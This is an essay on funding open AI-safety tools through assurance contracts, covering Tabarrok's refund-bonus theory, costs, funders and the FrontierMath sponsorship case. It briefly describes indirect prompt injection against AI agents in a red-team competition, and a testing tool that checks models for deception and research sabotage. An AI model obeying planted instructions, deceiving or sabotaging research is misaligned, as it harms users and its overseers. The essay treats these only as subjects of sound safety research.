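# Could assurance contracts pay for open AI alignment infrastructure?

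## What assurance contracts are and what they would pay for

An assurance contract is an agreement to help pay for a shared project only if enough other people do too. An organizer sets a threshold, which may be a sum of money or a number of contributors, and collects pledges until a deadline. If the pledges reach the threshold, they become binding and the organizer carries out the project. If they fall short, nobody pays, and anyone who paid in advance gets a refund. Economists also call this a provision point mechanism. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter have made the rule familiar.

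Assurance contracts might suit open alignment infrastructure, meaning freely available tools for studying and testing the safety of AI systems. Many AI developers and researchers would use these tools, but each has little reason to pay for something its rivals will get free. Whether an assurance contract would help depends on why people don't pay for shared goods.

### Two reasons not to contribute

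A public good is something that people can use without paying for it and without using it up. Many goods have only one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives ocean fish stocks as an example of a good that is open to all but runs down with use. Satellite networks and academic journals can serve one more user at no loss to the rest, but their owners can shut out people who do not pay, so economists call them excludable goods or club goods. A stable climate has both properties. The paper argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because the benefits spread to everyone while the costs fall on the company that does the work.

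The usual explanation for this kind of shortfall is free riding, which means using a good that others paid for while contributing nothing. Another explanation is the assurance problem, in which people hold back because they fear that others will not contribute enough and their own money will be wasted. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses a story about a flood to distinguish the two.

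Suppose a river is flooding a plain. A six-foot dike will hold the water back, but a lower one would be useless. Each resident decides alone whether to help build the dike. The table gives Tabarrok's payoffs for one resident under three rules.

| Rule for starting work | Resident's choice | Payoff if the others do not help | Payoff if the others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
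| No rule | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Only if enough people turn up | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Only if enough people turn up | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Only if everyone agrees | Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Only if everyone agrees | Help | 0 | 900 |

Without a rule, a resident does better by staying home whatever the others do, but the reason depends on whether they help. If the others don't help, a resident who turns up loses 100 on a dike that will not hold. Staying home in this case isn't free riding, because there is no one else's work to benefit from. If the others do help, the dike gets built anyway, and the resident is better off by 50 staying home than helping.

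To support the distinction, Tabarrok imagines a town on a flood plain where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbors. Residents will help only if they expect the others to help, because even a scrupulous person does not want to waste effort on a project that will fail, so the plain can flood even though none of them is a free rider.

Now suppose the mayor asks volunteers to meet at the town hall and announces that work will begin only if enough of them come to raise the dike to six feet in time. This is an assurance contract with labor in place of money. A resident who turns up when too few others do now loses nothing instead of 100, so turning up carries no risk. But a resident who feels sure that enough others will come still gets 950 by staying home and only 900 by helping. Tabarrok allows that altruism or fear of the neighbors' censure might overcome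 that temptation, but self-interest alone will not. A plain refund therefore deals with the assurance problem but does not reduce the incentive to free ride.

The mayor can go further and promise to build the dike only if everyone in town agrees to help. Every resident is then a pivotal contributor, one whose pledge decides whether the threshold is reached, so nobody can stay home and still get a dike. But this makes the arrangement fragile, because a single refusal, even a mistaken one, stops the dike from being built and leaves the town exposed to floods.

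The philosopher David Schmidtz drew the same distinction in his 1991 book *The Limits of Government*, using an AIDS research project as his example. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the book, describes his contract as a sort of money-back guarantee and agrees that free riders remain. Schmidtz thought they might matter less than economists suppose, because some people enjoy taking part and an organizer can sometimes reserve part of the benefit for contributors, for instance by offering a vaccine only to people who helped fund the research. He also observed that some of the people who refuse are honest holdouts, who do not want the project at the price. The review points out that if the organizer drops the holdouts from the list and tries again with the rest, free riders have every reason to pose as holdouts in the first round.

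### Where the idea came from

People paid in advance for things that did not yet exist long before there was a theory of assurance contracts. In eighteenth-century Germany, publishers sold books before printing them, usually at a discount, to cover the costs. Johann Heinrich Zedler offered a collection of Martin Luther's works this way in 1728. He used the payments for later volumes to pay the bills for earlier ones, and in 1733, with the final volume out and no more payments to come, he had trouble paying the last bills. An assurance contract adds a threshold to this kind of subscription, and a refund if too few people subscribe.

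David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the whole project fails if he drops out. He thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, because each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the others. Hardly anyone in a group that large is pivotal in the way each of the two neighbors is.

Economists came back to the problem in the twentieth century. In Tabarrok's account of the literature, Amartya Sen drew attention to the two problems inside the standard model in 1967, and Brubaker became an early advocate of assurance contracts in 1975. Palfrey and Rosenthal published the classic formal treatment in 1984. In 1989, Bagnoli and Lipman published a version in which people choose how much to give, not only whether to. Tabarrok added the refund bonus in 1998, a payment to pledgers on top of their refund if the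 project falls short.

In a later essay, Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, Tabarrok describes his contract as a modified form of crowdfunding. He says that ordinary crowdfunding solves the assurance problem but does not fully solve free riding. Backers on Kickstarter, which opened in 2009, also get rewards for their pledges, often the product itself, so Kickstarter's success is weaker evidence than it looks that crowdfunding can pay for goods anyone can have for free.

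### Evaluation suites, reference models and red-team datasets

An evaluation is a test of an AI model. The documentation for *Inspect*, a free software framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the questions or tasks, each with a target answer or grading guidance. In one sample question, people carry a pair of boots between rooms, and the model must say where the boots were at the beginning. A solver puts each question or task to the model, in the simplest case with a single prompt. In harder cases, it lets the model work through many steps with tools. A scorer then grades the output.

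An evaluation suite is a collection of such tests, ready to run. Inspect Evals, the companion to Inspect, has more than 200, in areas including coding, reasoning, knowledge and the behavior of AI agents. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes some of Inspect's users. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves." METR, an independent evaluator, built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect, and other government institutions have adopted Inspect too. When Inspect Evals launched, UK AISI counted commercial frontier labs among Inspect's contributors.

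A good like this needs upkeep. A London nonprofit now maintains the suite, and the notes to its November release, Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), describe some of the work. One evaluation does not run on recent versions of Python because it needs a package that the installer omits for those versions. The maintainers accept code only from people they have approved, and ask everyone else to report problems and send in logs.

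An interpretability-ready reference model is an open model released with everything a researcher needs to study its inner workings. To find out when a model learned a skill, or from which documents, a researcher needs more than the weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model. They also need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. On November 30, 2026, the nonprofit Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes 1,707 checkpoints along with the data, code and evaluation results, and Ai2 made it because researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware.

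Olmicro is too new to have much of a record, but many researchers have used its predecessors. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which models acquire skills, using Ai2's earlier Olmo models and *Pythia*, a similar family from 2023. The study needed closely spaced public checkpoints, so it could not use models whose developers had published only the final weights. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists other cases. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical applications. Arb Research and its university partners searched Olmo 3's training data and found that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

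A red-team dataset is a collection of attacks made on a system to find its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one from a public competition. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey it. The organizers selected 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of bad behavior. They published the testing software and some of the attacks on open-weight models, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. Partner labs received the complete attack data on their own models and on the open-weight ones. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full competition data.

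Developers do use open safety datasets, but *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 of them, found that the choice of datasets in publications accompanying new models is highly idiosyncratic. It may therefore be hard to find several labs willing to pay for the same dataset.

Copying any of these tools costs next to nothing, and an additional user takes nothing away from the others. The owner decides whether people can have them without paying. Inspect Evals and Olmicro are free to download, which makes them public goods. The competition's attack data is partly a public good and partly a club good, because only the partner labs and the two government institutes get the larger sets.

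Copying a test does not make it less useful, but publishing it can. If the questions end up in training data, a model may score well because it has already seen them, and the Arb Research result suggests that rewording them does not reliably prevent this. For this reason, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on safety tests, publishes the scores but keeps the test items private, so only the scores are a public good. Reference models do not have this problem, but they do become outdated. Pythia's largest model, for example, scores at around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

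Five feet of dike is useless, but each of these tools would have some value even if only partly built. For example, 100 evaluations are still worth having if the plan was for 200. Tabarrok limits his argument to goods that come in lumps, such as a bridge, and to goods whose efficient size people can work out beforehand. According to the review of Schmidtz's book, a contract can pay for any stated amount of a divisible good, but somebody has to set the amount. A reference model is perhaps the closest to a dike, since a training run that stops halfway leaves a much poorer model. For an evaluation suite or a red-team dataset, the organizer largely chooses the threshold.

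### Four labs and one evaluation suite

Suppose an evaluation suite costs $12 million to build and four competing AI labs would all use it. Each lab's valuation, the most it would pay to have the suite exist, is $5 million. A lab that built the suite alone would lose $7 million, so none will build it alone. Yet the suite is worth $20 million to the four labs together, $8 million more than it costs. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay $3 million and gain $2 million.

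The same two difficulties arise here as on the flooded plain. A lab that spends $3 million while the others spend nothing loses its money and gets no suite. A lab that expects the other three to cover the whole cost would rather keep its $3 million and use the suite for free. The other three might do so, because each would still gain $1 million after paying $4 million. An assurance contract with a threshold of $12 million removes the risk of paying for nothing, but it does not by itself stop a lab from hoping that the other three will pay.

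The numbers are invented, and in some respects the example makes the mechanism look better than it should. All four labs want the suite equally and know this about one another, so no lab that declines to pay because it doesn't want the suite could be mistaken for a free rider. The suite is either built in full or not at all, and the labs pay for it once, with no money set aside for upkeep. In another respect, the example makes the mechanism look worse than it should. Academic researchers and government institutes would also use an open suite, and its value to them would add to the $20 million, but nobody has asked them to pay.

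## What open safety tools cost and who pays for them now

If the evaluation suite in the four-lab example had cost $1 million instead of $12 million, any one of the labs would have gained by paying for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who have the means and motive to provide a public good regardless of what others do. The case for an assurance contract therefore depends partly on what safety tools cost and who already pays for them. Some AI labs pay for open safety tools on their own.

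### Building, running and upkeep

A suite of evaluations can be cheap to build if the tests already exist. In autumn 2025, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals, which Generality Labs now maintains. The collection held more than 90 evaluations, and Arcadia valued its work since January at roughly £110,000. This work involved adapting, reviewing and repairing tests that other researchers had mostly invented.

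New tests cost more. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, lists a $200,000 donation for the pilot of one new benchmark. Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost far more. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a group of donors, raised about $38 million for METR, the research institute RAND, and a project called Canary to develop and use such tests. METR's share was about $17 million.

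Upkeep is cheaper, but it has to be paid for every year. Arcadia needed £90,000 to employ the equivalent of about three full-time staff on Inspect Evals for three months, or £360,000 a year at that rate.

Users of a suite also have to pay for the computing time to run it, even though the software may be free. Agents that work through many steps use a lot of computing time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a study of ways to shorten these tests, gives a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. The price varies widely with the test and the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version of the benchmark that includes images. A developer may need dozens of passes while building a model.

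Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares that cost with those of other evaluations as of April 2026.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent, a full set of assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
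| PaperBench | One agent, attempts to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The same, eight runs each | About $320,000 |

The last row matters because agents are erratic. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight runs. These bills are minor for a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model, but significant for a university group. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year.

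Some of this spending is duplication. Hugging Face describes a lab, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run mostly the same tests on mostly the same models, because hardly anyone publishes results in enough detail for others to reuse. A contract that paid only for building a test suite would not lower any of these bills. An archive of detailed results would also be a public good, and might save outside researchers more than another free suite would.

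For a reference model, most of the published cost is computing. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 took about 56 days to train the 32-billion-parameter version on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Ai2 then ran one stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1. At the same rate, the extra training would add about $226,000.

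These figures leave out a good deal. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs of the whole Olmo 3 series and reports the earlier experiments separately. Ai2 used another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip at the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data. Larger models cost more. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million GPU-hours for the main training run of an open model with 70 billion parameters at a Swiss supercomputing center. At Ai2's rate, that would cost $12 million, though the chips differ. None of these sums includes salaries.

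Studying a reference model can also be expensive. The nonprofit EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, or 2,464 in all. Running a standard set of tests on all of them could cost more than training the models did.

Published costs for red-team data are hard to find. The nearest figure is for a proposed harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the organizer could not responsibly publish them, so they are a poor candidate for an open dataset. Ordinary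 attacks on chatbots and agents presumably cost much less to collect.

### What labs pay for on their own

Google DeepMind has twice released large sets of interpretability tools for Gemma, its family of small open models. The tools are mainly sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces people may be able to interpret. Making the first set, Gemma Scope, took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second set came out in December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it and believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

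Anthropic released Petri, an automated testing tool, in October 2025. One AI model plays the user in conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research.

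So a single lab will sometimes pay for a public good. From each of these releases, the lab gets something its rivals do not, and it keeps that benefit even if they use the tools without paying. Anthropic needed a tool like Petri for its own models, and once it had one, sharing it cost little extra. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open research of this kind. Researchers who use the tools then spend their time finding out how Google's models work.

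By the same reasoning, labs will probably keep some tools and data private. Gemma Scope works on Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, but not on Gemini, Google's leading model. Training data and checkpoints would help a rival see how a lab built its model, so a lab that competes on quality has a reason to withhold them. Private test questions lose some of their value once published.

Labs also ration access to unreleased models, and a free evaluation suite doesn't help someone who can't access the model. Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single capped connection with other testers, and that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that labs give this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

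The free tools a lab releases also depend on its own research plans. When Google DeepMind published *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team responsible had already lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team hoped the tools would still be useful to others, but outside researchers can hardly count on a third set.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit that also maintains Inspect. Anthropic could afford to build Petri alone, but it said people across the industry would find the results more credible if no AI lab controlled the tool.

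### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is an example of a test that the whole industry uses but a single lab paid for. Epoch AI wanted a set of mathematics problems hard enough to challenge the best models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems and has access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

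Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until just before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. In its demonstration, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while other leading models scored less than 2%.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong. In a reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract had not barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

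None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was accurate. But he also said, as quoted in The Decoder, that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. The arrangement still damaged the benchmark, because outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had an advantage.

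Free riding did not deter OpenAI here because the good it bought was largely excludable. Its rivals could see their own scores, but only OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. If four labs had shared the cost, each would have had a reason to stop the other three from seeing the solutions, and they might have agreed that none of them should. But a funding threshold alone would not have produced that agreement, so the organizer would have had to write terms on ownership, access and disclosure into the contract before anyone pledged.

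Epoch AI has promised that in future it will disclose sponsorship and access from the start, and its list of funders is now detailed. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the pilot of a newer benchmark made of problems that no human has solved. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data and for software to check answers to the newer problems.

### Nonprofits, governments and donors

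The reference models with the most complete public records come from nonprofits and public institutions, including EleutherAI, Ai2 and the Swiss team behind Apertus. Ai2 leads a $152 million project to build open models for scientists, with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Jon Peddie Research reports that Ai2 will spend the new funding mainly on computing. The NSF has also supported the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the inner workings of large open models without owning the hardware to run them.

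Even $152 million is not enough to compete at the frontier. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026 to pursue research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money. Ai2 is continuing with Olmo. A public grant can pay for an open model of moderate size, but a contract organized by researchers probably could not pay for one that matches the leading commercial models.

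The UK government pays through its AI Security Institute, which created Inspect and has funded work on Inspect Evals under contract since January 2025. Venture capital also contributes a little. In June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced grants from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to a group of projects that included SWE-bench.

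Much of the remaining money comes from philanthropy, and a large part of that comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It distributes money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. Over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner.

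Coefficient Giving's grants are large compared with the cost of the tools described so far. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026, on top of $600,000 for computing in July, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. This is patronage, meaning voluntary gifts from one or a few donors with no condition on what others give. A donor that can give $22.7 million can fund an evaluation suite without an assurance contract.

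There may soon be many more such patrons. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger how public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would change American philanthropy. Berger cited an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would be the main source of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of their assets each year, Berger said, they would give around $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

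That figure is a projection of future gifts, and it depended on two listings that had not happened when Berger spoke in late summer. It also covers every cause those donors might choose, from global health to animal welfare. But one percent of it would be $400 million a year, several hundred times Inspect Evals' 2025 staffing request.

### Money, independence or upkeep

There is therefore little sign of a general shortage of money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses Ransohoff's argument that the new funds will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. But some groups are still short of money, especially university researchers and small evaluators who have to pay for their own test runs.

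Independence is scarcer, and more philanthropy may not supply it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that if the next wave of safety funding comes from people who own shares in AI companies, outside scrutiny of those companies will rise and fall with their share prices. Berger thinks philanthropy has a natural role because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Both can be right, since a donor who owns Anthropic shares is separate from the company and does not get to see the test questions, but may still be slower to fund work that could hurt the company.

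Money from several rival labs would have a similar flaw, since the companies being tested would still be paying for the tests. But no single lab could set the terms, and some competing companies have paid into shared funds before.

The clearest gap is in upkeep. In autumn 2025, Arcadia asked the UK AI Security Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff on Inspect Evals, up from 1.5. Use of the suite and the number of outside contributions to review were both growing. The institute's three-month, £53,000 contract covered only 1.2 staff, because of budget limits and a new requirement to include tax. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly.

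Some tests had already stopped working because of an update to a software package they relied on, and other changes could alter results without anyone noticing. Some users did not trust the code and ran their own quality checks, so several organizations were doing the same work. These users included staff at the British and American government institutes, who sometimes needed the tests for decisions about unreleased models.

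Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund to fill the gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget for small grants, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Other maintenance work gets even less funding. One developer spent a month improving Inspect on a small grant, then reported to Manifund that Meridian Labs had based parts of two software packages on the work. In the same report, the developer asked for another $10,000 to cover the following month.

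Arcadia's proposal mentions no funding from AI labs for Inspect Evals, although £360,000 a year is a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. If a lab valued the suite at close to the $5 million in the four-lab example, it would gain even by paying the full cost itself. Labs may value the suite much less because they have their own tests, or each may be content to let the British government pay.

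An ordinary assurance contract would do little to address either possibility. A lab that can cover the full cost doesn't need the promise of a refund, because it won't lose its money if others fail to contribute. The contract could still help if labs would pay a quarter of the cost but resent paying all of it for their competitors' benefit. Even then, the organizer would have to collect new pledges every time the money ran out.

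## Theory when contributors' valuations are known

Game theory can predict what the four labs would do under different versions of the contract. The predictions assume that each lab knows what the suite is worth to the others and cares only about its own gain. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no lab can gain by changing only its own choice. A choice is dominant if it is a lab's best option whatever the others do. An organizer would like pledging to be dominant, because then no lab has to guess what the others will do.

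### The four-lab game without a bonus

The suite costs $12 million, and each of the four labs values it at $5 million. The organizer could ask each lab for $3 million and go ahead only if all four pledge, or ask each for $4 million and go ahead if any three pledge. The table shows one lab's gain in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Other labs that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
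|---|---|---|---|
| All four labs at $3 million | None, one or two | 0 | 0 |
| All four labs at $3 million | Three | 2 | 0 |
| Any three labs at $4 million | None or one | 0 | 0 |
| Any three labs at $4 million | Two | 1 | 0 |
| Any three labs at $4 million | Three | 1 | 5 |

If the organizer needs all four labs, all four pledging is an equilibrium, since a lab that withdrew would give up $2 million. But if two or more labs refuse, no lab can save the project by changing only its own choice, so that is an equilibrium too. Of the 16 possible combinations of choices, 12 are equilibria, and 11 of those produce no suite. With 25 contributors, as Tabarrok points out, there are more than 33 million equilibria, and only one produces the good.

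A lab loses nothing by pledging under this contract, but it also gains nothing if someone else refuses. Tabarrok then assumes that agreeing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. For a lab, this might be a legal review. A lab that expects someone else to refuse will now refuse too, so only two equilibria remain: everyone pledges or nobody does.

If the organizer needs only three of the four labs to pay, each lab would prefer to be the one that doesn't. A lab might announce early that it has no budget for evaluations, hoping that the others will go ahead without it. If two labs try this, nobody gets the suite.

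### Letting contributors choose the amount

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, modeled an ordinary assurance contract in which each person can pledge any amount toward a streetlight. They proved that, under a strict definition of equilibrium, the group always gets the streetlight if it is worth more to them than it costs.

They also found that the possible outcomes are exactly those in the core, meaning the outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by making its own arrangements. For the evaluation suite, the core contains every way of splitting the $12 million in which no lab pays more than $5 million. So the labs are sure to get the suite, and they might split the cost equally, but three of them might instead pay $4 million each while the fourth free rides.

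Whether theory predicts that people will fund a good depends on the definition of equilibrium. Suppose a good costs $1 and two people each value it at 60 cents. If both pledge nothing, neither can gain by changing their pledge alone, because neither would pay the whole dollar. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this outcome by assuming that nobody pledges as much as the good is worth to them, even by mistake. Each person then knows that the other will pledge less than 60 cents, so a pledge of 40 cents or less can never be enough to fund the good. A larger pledge might be, and a failed pledge costs nothing, so both pledge more than 40 cents. Each then leaves less than 60 cents to be raised, which the other gains by pledging.

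A lab's managers may not reason this carefully, and if they don't, the equilibria in which too few labs pledge are possible again. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows everyone else's valuation and that everyone wants the good at least a little. They found that a little uncertainty about valuations does little harm, but with more uncertainty, people may pledge less and hope that others will cover the rest.

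Their main result applies to a good that comes in one all-or-nothing unit, but an evaluation suite can be built in part. Suppose two people each value a first streetlight at $1 and a second at 70 cents. One light costs $1, and two cost $2.30 in total. Two lights are best for the pair, but to fund both, one person must pay at least $1. That person could pay $1 less, lose only the second light, and come out 30 cents ahead. An organizer who promised to build as many evaluations as the money allowed would have the same problem, because a lab that gave less would lose only the last few evaluations.

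Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting money in rounds, one light at a time, and stopping as soon as a round falls short. A contributor who holds back in an early round risks losing all the later lights. An organizer could likewise raise money for 100 evaluations and then for the next 100. But the proof for several lights requires contributors to reason even more carefully.

### Adding a refund bonus

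Tabarrok's refund bonus makes the labs' reasoning much simpler. Suppose the organizer promises that if the campaign fails, each lab that pledged will receive $0.2 million. In the table, this changes every zero under "Gain from pledging" to 0.2 and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

If the organizer needs all four labs, pledging is now the dominant strategy. A lab that refuses gets nothing, while a lab that pledges collects $0.2 million if another lab refuses and gains $2 million if the other three pledge. So all four pledge, and the organizer never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which costs nothing if it prevents a bank run.

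The bonus's backer risks at most $0.6 million, because the campaign can fail only if at least one lab refuses, and then no more than three labs are owed the bonus. In theory, the bonus can be tiny, but it has to exceed the cost of pledging. If a legal review costs each lab $50,000, a bonus of $10,000 will not be enough.

Someone also has to put up the bonus money before the campaign starts. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) acknowledge in *Signaling Quality* that organizers may be short of cash and reluctant to risk it. The $0.6 million is more than Inspect Evals needed for a year of staffing in 2025, so a nonprofit would probably need a donor to back the bonus.

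Tabarrok describes his dominant assurance contract with three numbers, F, S and K. The organizer offers it to N people. If fewer than K accept, the organizer pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays S, and the organizer spends C on a good worth V to everyone. In the four-lab contract, F is $0.2 million, S is $3 million, and K and N are both four. The gains are:

- For a person who accepts: F if the contract fails, and V − S if it succeeds.
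- For a person who declines: 0 if the contract fails, and V if it succeeds.

When K equals N, the contract fails if anyone declines, so a person who declines always gets 0. Accepting is dominant as long as F is above 0 and V is above S. Tabarrok's organizer is a profit-seeking entrepreneur who would charge each lab just under V, or nearly $20 million in total for a $12 million suite. He expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down to C/N, which is $3 million per lab, but a nonprofit could charge that price from the start.

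Such a contract gives every contributor a veto, as did the mayor's offer to build only with everyone's help. A buyer who needs assets from many owners has a similar problem, since any owner can hold out. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), an experiment by Tabarrok and two colleagues found that refund bonuses help with these holdouts.

The organizer can avoid the veto by setting K below N, but then accepting is no longer a dominant strategy. If K other people accept, a person who declines gets V instead of V − S. For example, if the contract needs only three of the four labs, a lab that is sure the other three will accept would rather decline and get $5 million than accept and get $1 million, however large the bonus is.

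The bonus helps a little. A lab that expects the campaign to fail will now pledge to collect the bonus, so in every equilibrium where no lab chooses at random, exactly three pledge and the campaign succeeds. But the contract does not determine which lab stays out. If the labs cannot agree, each may decide at random whether to pledge. In the equilibrium where all four do this with the same probability of pledging, that probability is about 49%, and the campaign succeeds only about 30% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 43% and 21%.

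If the good is excludable, accepting is dominant for any K, because a person who declines gets nothing even if the contract succeeds. The organizer could therefore make the contract work with three labs by denying the suite to any lab that did not pay, but the suite would then be a club good rather than open infrastructure.

### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

Tabarrok's contract has a fixed price. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, designed a bonus for campaigns in which people choose how much to pledge. The organizer sets aside a pool of money, B. If the campaign fails, contributors get refunds and share the pool in proportion to their pledges. Call a contributor's valuation v, their pledge x, the total of all pledges P, and the threshold C. The contributor's gain is:

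- v − x if P is at least C.
- B × x / P if P is less than C.

If pledges fall short of the threshold, each contributor gets a larger share of the bonus pool by pledging more. A person who pledged $1 when nobody else pledged anything would take the whole pool, so others have a strong reason to pledge too. Zubrickas showed that in equilibrium this competition raises total pledges to the threshold, so nobody collects a bonus.

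If the pool is too large, contributors will prefer failure. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) limits the pool to the good's net value, which is the sum of everyone's valuations minus the cost. For the suite, that limit is $20 million minus $12 million, or $8 million.

The reason is that a contributor can lower a pledge slightly, so that the campaign just fails, and collect a bonus of about B × x / C. The contributor will refrain only if v − x is at least as large as the bonus, so nobody will pledge more than v × C / (B + C). *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) sets out this limit. The next table gives the limit for the four labs, in millions of dollars.

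| Bonus pool | Most that any lab will pledge | Least that a lab can end up paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 2.5 | No equilibrium |

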